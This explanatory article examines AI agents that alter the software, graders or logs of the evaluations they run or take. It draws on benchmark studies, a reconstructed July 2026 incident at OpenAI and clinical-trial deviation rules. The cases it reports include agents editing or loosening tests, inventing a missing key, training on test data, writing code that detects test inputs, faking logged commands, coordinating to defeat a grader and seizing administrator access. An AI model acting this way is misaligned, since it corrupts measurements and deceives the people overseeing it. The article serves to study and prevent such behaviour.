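# Keeping AI agents that run tests from altering the system they measure

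## What happens when a test agent can change the system it tests?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files and click through websites. Companies and researchers now use such agents to test ordinary software, AI models and other agents. To run a test, the agent often has to install packages, restart servers, create accounts and fill databases. The permissions it needs for this work often also let it change the software it is testing, the code that computes the score, or the log of what happened. If it changes any of these, a passing result may not apply to the system the testers meant to measure.

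Engineers have long known that measuring a system can change it, which they call the probe effect. A multimeter adds a little capacitance to the circuit it touches, and a few extra lines of logging can shift the timing of a parallel program enough to make a bug vanish. The disturbance from an agent has no fixed size that can be subtracted afterwards, because it depends on which steps the agent chooses. The agent may leave the system alone in one run and rewrite a configuration file in the next.

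### The parts of an evaluation

| Part | What it is | Who normally controls it |
|---|---|---|
| System under test | The software, model or agent whose behaviour the evaluators want to measure | The people who build it |
| Test agent | The AI agent that carries out the test: it sets up conditions, issues inputs and collects observations | The evaluators, who choose its model, instructions and permissions |
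| Harness | The code and infrastructure that start runs, supply tools and collect outputs | An engineering or evaluation team |
| Grader | The component, program or person that turns observations into a score | The evaluators or the benchmark's authors |
| Record | The logs, transcripts and saved files from which someone can later reconstruct what happened | The evaluation team, through the harness |

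A *run* is one execution of one test task, from its starting state to its score. *Write access* is permission to change a component, not just read or use it. The *test plan* is the document where the evaluators set in advance what they will measure, how they will measure it, and which changes the test agent may make.

*What makes a harness a harness* (2026) traces the term "harness" to software testing, where it meant the scripts and stand-in components that run code under controlled conditions. Machine-learning researchers then adopted it for the suites that test a model on standard tasks. An *agent harness* is the software around a language model that lets it act. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes agent harnesses from test suites. The table does the same, and counts an agent harness as part of the agent it drives.

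Evaluators need to take the same care in defining the boundary of the system under test. A test of a travel agent may include other AI agents that play a customer and a hotel. In *Testing Agentic Service Systems*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) treat these as actors that the harness supplies, and say evaluators should decide before the run which actors belong to the system under test. If two agents haggle over a price and the evaluators are judging both, the haggling is internal behaviour. If one of them plays an outside supplier, its messages are test input.

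Anthropic tried several ways of dividing responsibility and found that it worked best to have dedicated teams own the core infrastructure, while product teams and domain experts wrote most of the tasks and ran the evaluations. *ArchEval v0.5* (2026), a benchmark in which agents design parts of computer processors, divides responsibility among software components. An orchestrator starts and stops the run, an isolated container executes the scoring script, and a monitor saves the file changes, the logs and the score. The agent submits designs through a connector that offers the same few actions for every task, and it does not interact with the other components directly.

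### Why test agents get write access

ArchEval can keep its agent behind a narrow interface because other components handle the preparation. Often the agent has to handle it itself. Software needs the right versions of its libraries before its tests can run, and installing them is tedious, so people have gladly handed the work to agents. The set-up agent in *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025), a benchmark built from real software projects, gets a command line inside a container (an isolated software environment) and a prompt that gives its final objective as "to successfully run the tests of the project". *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) describes another set-up agent, Repo2Run, which can install packages, execute shell commands and edit the project's own code.

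A tester also has to create the situations it tests. To learn how a booking site treats a customer whose card has expired, the tester must create such a customer. Some tests do deliberate damage. In chaos engineering, testers break parts of a distributed system to see whether the rest keeps working. *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering* (Kikuta, Ikeuchi and Tajiri, 2025) describes ChaosEater, a set of agents that plans these faults and injects them, which requires more than read-only permissions.

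Some test agents need write access to repair the tests themselves. In *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair*, Lee (2026) studied a group of agents that tested the user interface of a large business application. Only one in ten families of test scenarios worked on the first attempt, and one agent had the job of analysing each failure and rewriting the test script. Without that agent's write access, most of the suite would never work.

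Agents sometimes have write access they don't need because it makes setup easier. According to *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), the container is simpler to set up when the grading scripts, tests and logs are kept in the agent's own workspace, where the agent can edit them.

Evaluators can refuse to let a test agent change the system it tests. In *WitnessGym* (2026), an agent has to write a Java test that exposes a bug planted in a program, and it may create or edit only test files. A run succeeds if the test compiles, exposes the bug, and leaves every production file and build setting unchanged. But the evaluators had already planted the bug and supplied the command that replays the test, and those tasks are much of the work for which other test agents need broader permissions.

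### What an agent can alter

An agent with these permissions can alter the system under test, its environment, the scoring, the record, and the conditions of later runs.

An agent that changes a setting or patches a source file alters the system under test. The *environment* is what the system depends on but does not contain, such as libraries, neighbouring services, test data and user accounts. The boundary between the two depends partly on how the testers define it. A booking service's own database is presumably part of the service and a payment company's test server presumably is not, but only the test plan can confirm this.

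Changes to the scoring can be very small. In Lee's study, the repairing agent loosened a check that a value equals 5 so that it accepted any value other than zero or nothing. In another suite, it deleted a test case that kept failing, and the final report showed a 100% pass rate for the remaining cases.

Agents can also change the record of what they did. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes an investigation in which agents under evaluation had faked tool calls. As a result, some logged commands differed from the ones executed in roughly 7% of the transcripts examined, though the differences were always small.

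An agent can affect later runs without changing the grader. This is the easiest effect to overlook, because the run that makes the change may itself have a sound score. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) cites a report by the UK AI Security Institute of an agent that left behind instructions and files, which agents in later runs found and used. Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the version history left by earlier attempts.

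### Why an agent makes the change

A test agent may make the same edit because the task requires it, as a side effect of other work, as a well-meant repair, or to raise a score.

ChaosEater is the clearest example of a system whose test agents are required to change what they test. Its agents first define normal behaviour, such as the number of server processes that must stay up, and write scripts that check for it. They then inject faults while the scripts run. If a script fails, another agent rewrites the system's configuration, and the cycle repeats until every script passes. In one case study, Kikuta and colleagues had configured a web server never to restart after a crash, and ChaosEater corrected this in all five runs.

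An agent can complete its task and also change something it was not asked to change. AppWorld is a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, and one of its tasks is to request money from coworkers who have not paid their share of a dinner. The correct run sends three requests. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) edited that run to send the last request twice, and AppWorld's tests still passed it. Agents also repeat requests on their own when they cannot tell whether the first attempt took effect; in AppWorld's own baseline runs, 29 failed runs issued the same payment request twice. Abrich borrows two terms from program specification: the *postcondition*, that the requested change happened, and the *frame condition*, that nothing else changed. AppWorld's tests checked the postcondition well but the frame condition inconsistently. Isolating the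 grader from the agent would not have helped, because the duplicate request does not affect the grader.

An agent may make a change to get a stuck test running again or only to raise a score, and the evidence often fits both explanations. The deleted test case in Lee's study, for example, could have been a botched repair or a way to reach 100%. Lee calls it avoidance, and adds that the system had no model of what each test was supposed to validate. The only feedback it got was whether the rerun passed. An agent in that position has no way to tell a repair from a change that weakens the test, whatever its motives, if it has any.

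It makes sense to classify changes by the part of the system they affect and to consider the reasons for them separately. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) does roughly this for agents that rewrite their own harness. It sorts bad edits by the operation that goes wrong: execution, evaluation, selection, recording, or propagation to later iterations. Selection has its own category because a self-improving agent also decides which version of itself to keep. An auditor assigns the category by comparing the code before and after the edit, without considering the agent's intent or whether the edit helped it. In the paper's opening example, two lines in an otherwise harmless update overwrite the measured accuracy with 1.0 just before saving it, so the saved number is wrong whatever the agent's motive.

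### A repair can spoil the result as thoroughly as a cheat

Matter studied how set-up agents behave when a correct set-up is impossible. He added a test to one real project, nonebot2. The test checks a message signature against a value derived from a secret key, but the key was nowhere in the project. The agent was SetupX, which Zhou, Ren and colleagues designed to get a project's tests and documented commands running (*SetupX*, 2026). It searched for the key and tried to guess it. It then invented a key, wrote a replacement package that returned it, and changed the signature in the test to match.

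The evaluation was meant to establish whether the project could be set up. It could not, but the altered test would have indicated that it could. The agent could charitably be called resourceful, since its prompt did not forbid what it did and it had to deliver working tests. But the result would have been just as wrong if the agent had written "passed" into the results file, and someone who saw only the score could not tell which had happened.

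The agent's motive affects what to do next, though not whether the number is usable. Clearer instructions may stop an agent that is too eager to fix things, but may do little about one that is trying to get a better score.

SetupX had a separate verifier agent that could not install packages or alter project files. Matter nevertheless found that SetupX marked most runs with invented dependencies as successful. Read-only access only prevents the verifier itself from changing the environment. If the set-up agent has already put a fake package in place, a verifier that only runs the tests will find that they pass.

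Forbidding test agents from repairing anything would leave broken tests in place, and those also give wrong answers. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing published computational results. A researcher at the company found that the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness nobody could reproduce exactly. After the fixes, and with a less restrictive agent harness, the model scored 95%, which suggests that the original score mostly reflected problems with the test.

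The people responsible for the evaluation repaired it, disclosed the change, and reported a new score. If a test agent had instead loosened the grader halfway through, and only on the tasks where it got stuck, the total would have mixed results from two different tests. Agents get stuck more often on hard tasks, so their repairs will tend to be concentrated where the system under test is weakest.

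### Testers that change their target, and targets that change their tester

A test agent can change the system it is supposed to measure, for example by adjusting a booking server so that a test can finish. This is easily confused with the case where the agent is itself the system under test and changes the harness, the grader or the record. In both cases, whoever set up the evaluation gave an agent write access across the boundary between the measuring tools and the system being measured. A tested agent is easier to suspect because it has an obvious use for a higher score. A test agent's changes are more likely to look like ordinary diligence, since it has no stake in the booking server.

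Most published evidence concerns agents being tested, rather than agents that run tests. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its old evaluation transcripts for models that had used their tools to cheat. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) put the scoring script in the tested agent's workspace and counted how often the agent edited it. Studies closer to the case of a test agent, such as those by Matter and by Lee, are much rarer. Findings about tested agents show what write access makes possible, but they are weaker evidence of how often a tester with nothing to gain would do the same.

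Often, however, one agent fills both roles. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gives an agent a small language model to improve by further training. According to *BAITBENCH* (2026), the agent receives a prompt naming the model and the benchmark, along with an evaluation file that scores the model on the benchmark's test set. The agent trains the model, measures it, and trains it again. Across 1,338 attempts at this kind of work, *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) counted an average of 3.82 training runs and 13.80 evaluations per attempt, or about 3.6 evaluations per training run. The agent tests the small model, but the model's score is also used to judge the agent's own work. Some agents in PostTrainBench trained on the test data or substituted another model for the one they had to improve.

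ChaosEater's agents both test the system and change it, by design. They write the checks, break the system, reconfigure it, and then update the checks to fit the new configuration. They are instructed to make minor adjustments to the checks that keep the experiment's original intent. The resulting system may well be sturdier, but the loop stops when all checks pass, so that result isn't an independent estimate of how sturdy the system was to begin with.

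### A booking service with 200 tasks

Suppose a company wants to know how well its booking service works. A test agent runs 200 tasks on the service, 100 easy and 100 hard, once each. The agent has administrator rights because it needs to create customers and restart the service. In 30 of the hard runs, it also changes one of the service's settings, and 27 of those runs then pass.

The setting may have been wrong, in which case the agent found a real fault and hid it by fixing it. The change may also have been left over from preparing a scenario, or it may have switched off what made those tasks hard. The number of passes is the same in each case. The 27 passes came from a service with the changed setting, but the company's customers will use the service with the old one, and its pass rate is unknown.

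## How often do agents change the test or its target, and why?

Nobody has published how often agents act like the one at the booking service. The evidence comes from related cases, in which developers let a model work on its own evaluations or researchers watched agents that were trying to score well. The rates in those studies range from zero to more than 90%, depending on the model, the task and the wording of the prompt.

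### Models that work on their own evaluations

In February 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that a new model had helped to evaluate itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports on the abilities and risks of Claude Opus 4.6, states that staff used the model extensively to debug its own evaluation infrastructure, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. The model was therefore working on the harness used to test it.

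Anthropic warns that a misaligned model, one with aims its developers did not intend, could influence the infrastructure that measures its capabilities. The company did not think this was a significant risk with Opus 4.6, because it considers dangerous, coherent misaligned goals unlikely in models trained by its current methods and found no evidence of them in this one. But it cautions that, as models improve and schedules stay tight, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

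Both reasons concern a model that works against its developers, but a harness can go wrong even when the model has no such aim. SetupX presumably had no hidden goals when it invented the missing key for nonebot2. The same system card describes Opus 4.6 as at times "overly agentic" in coding and computer use, taking risky actions without first asking the user. In a hurried debugging session, that habit seems a likelier source of trouble than hidden goals. The argument from missing evidence is also partly circular if the model helped repair the infrastructure used to test it for misaligned goals.

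Some of the evidence behind the release presumably did not depend on that infrastructure. Outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, also evaluated the model. Anthropic relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees to judge whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, because the model had roughly reached the thresholds on the automated tasks. A faulty harness would have distorted the benchmark scores more than that judgement.

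OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes the coding model as the company's first to be "instrumental in creating itself". The development team used early versions to debug the model's training, manage its deployment, and diagnose test results and evaluations. Diagnosis needs only read access, and OpenAI does not say whether the model edited any evaluation code or mention any risk from using it this way.

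In one of OpenAI's examples, GPT-5.3-Codex went beyond diagnosis and evaluated its own performance, both writing the grader and interpreting the scores. During early testing, a researcher wanted to know how much more work the model was getting done per turn. The model wrote simple text-matching rules to estimate how often it asked for clarification, how users reacted and how much progress it made. It then ran the rules over all the session logs and reported that users were happier and that it asked fewer clarifying questions. This may well be true, but a rule that mistook polite frustration for praise would also have made users seem happier.

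Neither disclosure mentions a distorted result or gives how many changes the models made. The disclosures show that two leading developers work this way, but not how often bad edits occur.

### Agents that train a model and then measure it

*PostTrainBench* does report counts. An agent gets 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor to improve a small base model, which can continue a text but has not been trained to follow instructions. Four small models and seven benchmarks make 28 pairings. The agent has unrestricted internet access and no starter code apart from the evaluation script. Its prompt forbids it to train on the benchmark's test data, edit the evaluation script or its templates, or use any small model other than the one supplied. After the run, the organisers score whatever model the agent submits.

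To catch violations, the organisers had another AI agent, built on GPT-5.1 Codex, read the code from each run and judge whether the agent being tested had trained on test data or used a forbidden model. A run that failed either check received the score of the untrained base model.

The organisers' prompt forbade agents to edit the harness, but they did not instruct the judge to check for such edits. In an earlier round with a simpler prompt, an agent running on OpenAI's Codex software had changed the evaluation framework's code to inflate its scores. The organisers responded with new prompts and the judge. They report no further harness edits, but the judge was not looking for them, so this is weak evidence that the edits stopped.

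In a later round with more agents, the judge flagged contamination 23 times across five agents. The table gives the details that *PostTrainBench* reports by agent, including the older GPT-5.1 Codex Max.

| Agent | Violations |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 flags in 84 runs, 8 of them on HumanEval, a set of Python exercises |
| Kimi K2.5 | Flags on four benchmarks, by the widest range of methods; in one run it submitted a ready-made model |
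| MiniMax M2.5 | Flags on GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and BFCL (a test of calling software functions) |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | One substantive flag |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | None |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | Trained on BFCL test data with three of the four small models; once used an outside model against the rules |

The agents here were both running tests and being tested, and they altered the small model in a way the rules prohibited. Because the small model had already seen the questions, its score would be misleading even if nothing was wrong with the evaluation script.

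Some of this looks deliberate. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that the purpose was to overfit. Claude Opus 4.6 copied test problems into its training data and, in one case, added a suffix to the function names but left the logic the same. Other cases may be honest mistakes. In the public copy of BFCL, the portion labelled "train" holds the evaluation questions, which GPT-5.1 Codex Max often failed to notice. Opus 4.6 once loaded a public training set that contains problems derived from HumanEval, an overlap that a careful human might also have missed.

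An agent can also lose track of a rule during a long run. Some benchmarks needed a paid OpenAI model for grading, and the rules barred agents from using it for anything else. About two and a half hours into one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted this restriction in its reasoning. After hours of training attempts that produced garbage, it used the paid model to write training examples anyway. The organisers think the restriction was probably no longer in the text the agent could see.

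In the hardest case to classify, Gemini 3 Pro had trained a small model on one conversation format, but the evaluation script used another. The agent changed the small model's configuration so that the script would misidentify it as a different type of model and apply the agent's chosen format. It didn't edit the script, and it disclosed what it had done in its final message. A rule against editing evaluation files doesn't cover this, although the change affected the measurement in much the same way as editing the script would have.

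*PostTrainBench* infers that more capable agents break the rules more, because Claude Opus 4.6 had both the highest average score (23.2%) and the most flags. I doubt the data are enough to support this conclusion.

Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6% and had no flags. The flag counts also come from different numbers of runs. Opus 4.6 had 84 runs, with about one flag for every seven, while Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 had only 28 runs each.

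### Tests that no honest answer can pass

PostTrainBench counts a violation only if the judge notices it. *ImpossibleBench* avoids this problem by making the tests impossible to pass honestly, so any pass reveals a violation. It adapts two existing benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (short programming problems) and SWE-bench (repairs to real software projects). Both grade code with unit tests, which are automatic checks that a function returns the right value. *ImpossibleBench* uses a language model to alter these tests so that they contradict the written task. For example, the task may be to write a function that recognises prime numbers, while the altered test passes only if the function rejects 7.

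In "one-off" tasks, one expected value is wrong. "Conflicting" tasks keep the correct check and add a second one that contradicts it. For SWE-bench, the researchers confirmed that both the original correct solution and an empty solution fail the altered tests, and discarded tasks where either passed. The agents were being tested and had no testing job of their own. They could read and edit the tests but were told not to modify them, and they could submit up to ten times, with feedback on the failures.

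GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. The SWE-bench agents had several tools and worked across many files, while the LiveCodeBench agents had one file and no tools, so the gap may be due to opportunity as much as difficulty. All eight models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models.

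Some agents edited the tests. Others left the tests alone and rigged the program they were writing in one of three ways. The program checked for the test input and returned the answer the test required, counted its own calls and answered differently the second time, or returned an object that compared as equal to anything. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their successful attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods.

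*ImpossibleBench* counts all of these passes as cheating, but an edited test can have a more innocent explanation. The altered test is wrong, so an agent that changes it back to match the written task has made a correct repair, though it has also disobeyed an instruction. The benchmark scores this the same as an edit that merely forces a pass. Code that recognises the test input is much harder to excuse, because it leaves the program worse than before.

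Stricter prompts made a large difference on the short problems and a small one on the real projects.

| Model and conflicting tasks | Cheating rate, looser prompt | Cheating rate, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% |
| o3, LiveCodeBench | more than 85% | 33% |
| GPT-5, SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, SWE-bench | 55% | 50% |

The loosest LiveCodeBench prompt told the agent to follow the specification and pass all tests, which is impossible when the two conflict. But dropping the demand to pass all tests still left GPT-5 and o3 above 85%. The strict prompt told the agent to examine the tests critically, to stop and explain the problem if one was inconsistent with the task, and not to shape its code around the tests. All of the prompts already forbade editing the tests, so the improvement probably came from giving the agent something acceptable to do when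 it got stuck, or from ruling out the other workarounds by name, but the experiment does not separate these two explanations.

Restricting access to the tests also helped. Hiding them cut the cheating rate to nearly zero, but the agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and blocked the edits. This worked especially well on models that cheated mainly by editing tests, such as Claude Opus 4.1, but it didn't stop agents from writing code that recognised the test.

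### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

OpenAI also gave agents impossible tasks, but by accident and on a far larger scale. In July 2026 it was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string called the flag. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, many with enough budget to run for days.

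In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other, but they all fetched software from the same internal package store, and some discovered they could leave messages there. Between July 8 and July 13, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. An unreleased research model powered about 95% of the agents in the attack that followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest.

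Within hours, the agents had worked out how to compute the flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper, and concluded from it that the grader would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI had not turned on any such check, so the agents would have received full marks for submitting the computed flag. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to defeat the check they expected.

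They went after several components at once:

- **The target programs.** Agents built easier versions of their targets and placed them in the package store's cache, hoping that the evaluation would load them. Wijk and colleagues never saw this succeed. OpenAI, in its own technical report, confirmed that agents had put a substitute in the cache under a trusted name, but found no evidence that any system ran it. Some agents also tried to crash their own targets to force a reload.
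- **The grader.** Agents left scripts behind that would send a message when grading began. One of these revealed the start of the command that launched the grader. The agents found no general way to fool it.
- **The record.** Agents learned to make a transcript show one command while another one ran. This is the source of the 7% figure for faked tool calls mentioned earlier. The investigators found them in at least 96 transcripts, all of them small trials.

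The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, grew out of the same project. About 700 agents took part. Wijk and colleagues had the reasoning of 100 agents classified, all of which joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 were classified as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' attempts. The main motive seemed to be understanding the grader for around 60% and finding solutions or attempts for roughly 30%, though the investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully.

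All of these agents were taking the test rather than running it. The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues had other agents read most of them, and these were the closest to pure testers. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. One missed a large amount of data for a draft figure, another invented differences between two datasets, and a third described a malicious change to a Hugging Face code repository without making clear that it was malicious. The investigators saw no sign of deliberate lying, but they were not confident that they would have caught it.

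The incident also shows that the rate of participation depends heavily on which agents are counted. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. But the investigators looked only at the 1,200 agents that had found the board, a small fraction of the tens of thousands launched. The agents were also copying each other's discoveries, so the 700 participants cannot be treated as 700 independent decisions to attack.

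On July 19, after the period that METR studied, agents gained administrator control over parts of OpenAI's research systems. According to OpenAI, this incident played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. In one run, agents based on a different unreleased model found credentials and code left by earlier agents and used them to regain access. Agents in that run also gained access to login tokens for several internal services, including the one that builds and tests software for the container system OpenAI uses for its evaluations.

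### Why they do it

Score-seeking is the obvious explanation for what happened in July. Under the instructions, only the specified flaw counted. The agents discussed this rule at length, and their reasoning contains many plans to deceive the grader. Score-seeking also fits the case in which Claude Opus 4.6 disguised copied test problems by renaming the functions, which a careless agent would have no reason to do.

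An agent with no score at stake might still tamper with a test to help the system under test, if it treats that system as a colleague. Many of the July agents took risks that could only help others. Some crashed their own targets or ended their runs early so that the rest could learn how the grader worked. This is limited evidence, because many of these agents believed that their own score was already lost, other agents put pressure on them, and one researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had included collaboration in certain cases.

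Ambiguous instructions only partly explain why agents change the test or its target. They may account for the mislabelled BFCL data, and the LiveCodeBench results suggest that clear wording can nearly eliminate cheating on small, self-contained tasks. But GPT-5 still cheated more than half the time on the larger SWE-bench tasks under the strict prompt, and in July the agents understood the rule and looked for ways around it.

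Over-eager repair can look just like cheating. It fits what the agents did in the studies by Lee and Matter, and perhaps much of the test-editing by Claude models. It is the most important explanation for test agents, whose job includes fixing things.

In most of these cases, the agent was stuck. Kimi K2.5 submitted a ready-made model after its own training attempts had failed, and SetupX needed a key that did not exist. OpenAI traces the first messages between its agents to training tasks in May that depended on files the agents could not reach. OpenAI had also trained the research model to be highly persistent, which helps with hard tasks but makes things worse when a task is impossible.

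However, ImpossibleBench contains only impossible tasks, and the METR investigation covered only agents that had found the message board, so neither shows how often agents cheat when they could succeed honestly. Claude Opus 4.6 performed best in PostTrainBench but still received the most flags, which doesn't seem to fit the explanation that agents cheat out of desperation.

### What nobody has measured

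The rate at which agents employed purely as testers make changes that the test plan does not allow is unknown. It would be the share of runs containing such a change, out of all runs in which the agent could change the system under test, the harness or the record. Lee and Matter came closest to measuring it, but each looked at a narrow setting, and Matter deliberately made the set-up impossible.

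To measure the base rate, researchers would need to give agents realistic permissions, no incentive to produce a pass, and a mix of solvable and unsolvable tasks, then compare every component before and after each run. Reading transcripts would not be enough. *ImpossibleBench* reports that language models monitoring the transcripts caught only 42–65% of the cheating on the altered SWE-bench tasks, so a count based on such a monitor could miss half of the cases.

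These studies don't compare agents with human testers, who also restart servers, patch configuration files and forget to record the changes, so it is hard to say how much of the problem is new.

Agents that run tests may have less incentive to produce a pass than the agents being tested, but they could still change the test or its target more often. They usually have wider permissions and routinely change settings as part of their work, so they have many more chances to change the wrong one.

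## Which changes belong to the test and which are deviations from it?

The agent at the booking service had to create customers and restart the service, but nobody had asked it to change the settings. Evaluators need a general way to tell these two kinds of change apart, and clinical trials have long had one. Doctors who run a trial also care for the people they are measuring. They can change a dose, skip a blood test or prescribe a second drug, often for good reasons, and any of these can alter the result.

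### How clinical trials define a deviation

In a clinical trial, the protocol serves as the test plan. The *sponsor*, usually a drug company, writes the protocol, an ethics committee approves it, and *investigators*, the doctors at each hospital, carry it out. The standard definition of a deviation comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where drug regulators and companies agree on common guidelines. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes the definition in *ICH guideline E3* (2012), a set of questions and answers about trial reports. A protocol deviation is any "change, divergence, or departure" from the study design or procedures in the protocol.

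The definition doesn't depend on motive or harm, so a nurse who draws blood a day late and a doctor who knowingly gives the wrong drug have both deviated. A smaller class, *important* deviations, covers those that may significantly affect the completeness, accuracy or reliability of the data, or a participant's rights, safety or well-being. Examples include enrolling people who fail a key eligibility rule and failing to collect the data needed to interpret the main outcome. Sponsors may adapt the examples to their own trial if they describe any substantial changes to the reviewer.

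EMA's document also encourages sponsors to replace the term "protocol violation", which people had used in several senses. The advice also suits test agents, because "violation" suggests a judgment about motive, and evaluators usually find a change before they know why the agent made it.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted both definitions in a draft guidance, *Protocol Deviations for Clinical Investigations of Drugs, Biological Products, and Devices* (2024), which gives many more examples. The FDA asked for comments by 28 February 2025 (Federal Register, 2024) but has not issued a final version, and its page still marks the document "Not for implementation". Even a final version would mostly contain recommendations. But the draft fills a gap, since regulators had historically offered little clarity on how to classify and manage deviations, according to Shah's *Protocol Deviations*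 (2026).

The FDA also tries to keep the list of deviations from growing too long. If a signature is missing from a hospital's log of who does what, someone should fix the log, but the FDA doesn't count the omission as a deviation because the protocol probably doesn't mention that signature.

### Deviations, amendments and planned adaptations

An *amendment* changes the protocol, normally after the ethics committee has approved the new version. A *planned adaptation* is a change the protocol already provides for, such as dropping the weaker of two doses after an interim analysis. A *deviation* departs from whichever version is in force.

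Whether a change counts as a deviation depends more on when it was made than on whether it was justified. Under the FDA's draft, any change that investigators make before it is approved is a deviation. They may act at once to remove an immediate hazard to a participant, but they must still report the change as a deviation. An approved exception for one patient, such as someone above the age limit, is also a deviation. The FDA wants such exceptions to be rare, because sponsors should make the protocol flexible enough to avoid them.

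The written international standard for clinical trials is stricter. Under EMA's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), whose main part took effect in July 2025, investigators should deviate from the protocol only where necessary to eliminate an immediate hazard. They should then inform the sponsor promptly and tell the ethics committee about the hazard, the change and any amendment they propose.

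Suppose a payment company's test server goes down while an agent is testing the booking service. If the test plan requires switching to a backup after five minutes without a response, an agent that does so is making a planned adaptation. If the plan doesn't cover this case, the agent should stop and ask the evaluators, who can amend the plan for the remaining runs. An agent that switches without asking has deviated from the test, even if the evaluators would have agreed.

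Amending the test plan does not fix earlier runs, which were done under the old plan. The evaluators have to repeat those runs, show that the difference does not matter, or report them separately from later runs.

### From the record to the report

Investigators in clinical trials document every deviation, including those the sponsor points out. They must include trivial ones, because a lapse that is harmless once may cause harm if it is repeated many times. The FDA asks sponsors to review minor deviations and reclassify them if their type or number warrants it.

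The sponsor sets the criteria for classifying deviations in each trial. The FDA wants the protocol to specify in advance which types of deviation will count as important, although sponsors can update the list as data accumulate. If sponsors chose the criteria only after seeing the results, they could exclude patients whose results were unfavorable. Under EMA's good-practice guideline, sponsors also define in advance the criteria for excluding participants from the analysis and give the reason for each exclusion.

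Evaluators should judge safety and data quality separately. In a clinical trial, a wrong dose can injure someone, whereas revealing too early which treatment a patient received may bias the result without injuring anyone. A software test can harm people outside the test, for instance by charging a real card or exposing a real customer's address. Evaluators should grade that harm even if it doesn't affect the score.

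The reach of a deviation also matters. The FDA distinguishes between deviations that affect one participant, such as a missed visit, those that affect one site, such as a hospital storing its drugs at the wrong temperature, and those that affect the whole study. A test agent's change may affect one run, every run on a server, or the entire evaluation. Evaluators who examine only the run where they found the change may miss most of the damage.

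The response to a deviation should be proportionate to its seriousness. When a breach is significant under EMA's guideline, the sponsor finds the root cause, corrects it and confirms that the correction worked. Sponsors can also set tolerance limits beforehand, so that an unusual number of deviations triggers a search for a systemic fault. If a hospital keeps breaking the protocol despite help, the FDA suggests closing it as a trial site.

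For a new drug application, the FDA asks sponsors to discuss important deviations in the body of the study report and list the affected participants in an appendix. Sponsors also submit a dataset of all deviations, with a variable that marks the important ones. Reviewers can use this dataset to check whether the sponsor left any important deviations unmarked.

### Five changes at the booking service

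Suppose the company writes a plan to measure the share of its 200 tasks in which the customer ends up with the right booking. Under the plan, the agent may create test customers and restart the service between tasks, but it may change nothing else.

| What the agent does | Classification | What the evaluators do |
|---|---|---|
| Restarts the service between two tasks | Allowed change | Log it and count the restarts |
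| Accidentally clears a cache while looking up a price | Deviation, probably minor | Record it, check that it changed no booking, and watch for repetition |
| Changes a faulty setting so that bookings go through | Important deviation | Restore the setting, repeat the run, and report the fault as a finding |
| Loosens the check on the booking date | Important deviation | Score the saved output again with the original check |
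| Deletes a line from the log | Important deviation, unless another copy shows what the line contained | Recover the line, or report that the record is incomplete |

The same restart in the middle of a task would be a deviation. Even the allowed restarts should be counted. If the service keeps working only because the agent restarts it every ten tasks, the pass rate is accurate only for a service that is restarted regularly, and customers may get worse results without those restarts.

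The cache change is minor only because the company is measuring correct bookings. If it were measuring response times, an empty cache could ruin the result. Evaluators therefore need to know what the test measures before they can judge how serious a change is.

The unrequested repair is the easiest to excuse because the company will probably want to keep it, but any run after it measures a different service. The exception for immediate hazards would rarely justify the repair. If test bookings start reaching real hotels, the agent can remove the hazard by stopping the run, without changing the setting. If the plan did not provide for stopping the run, the agent should report that as a deviation too.

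An edit to the scoring matters even if the old check was wrong, because other runs may have failed for the same reason. The evaluators should correct the check through an amendment and rescore all 200 runs, whether the scores go up or down.

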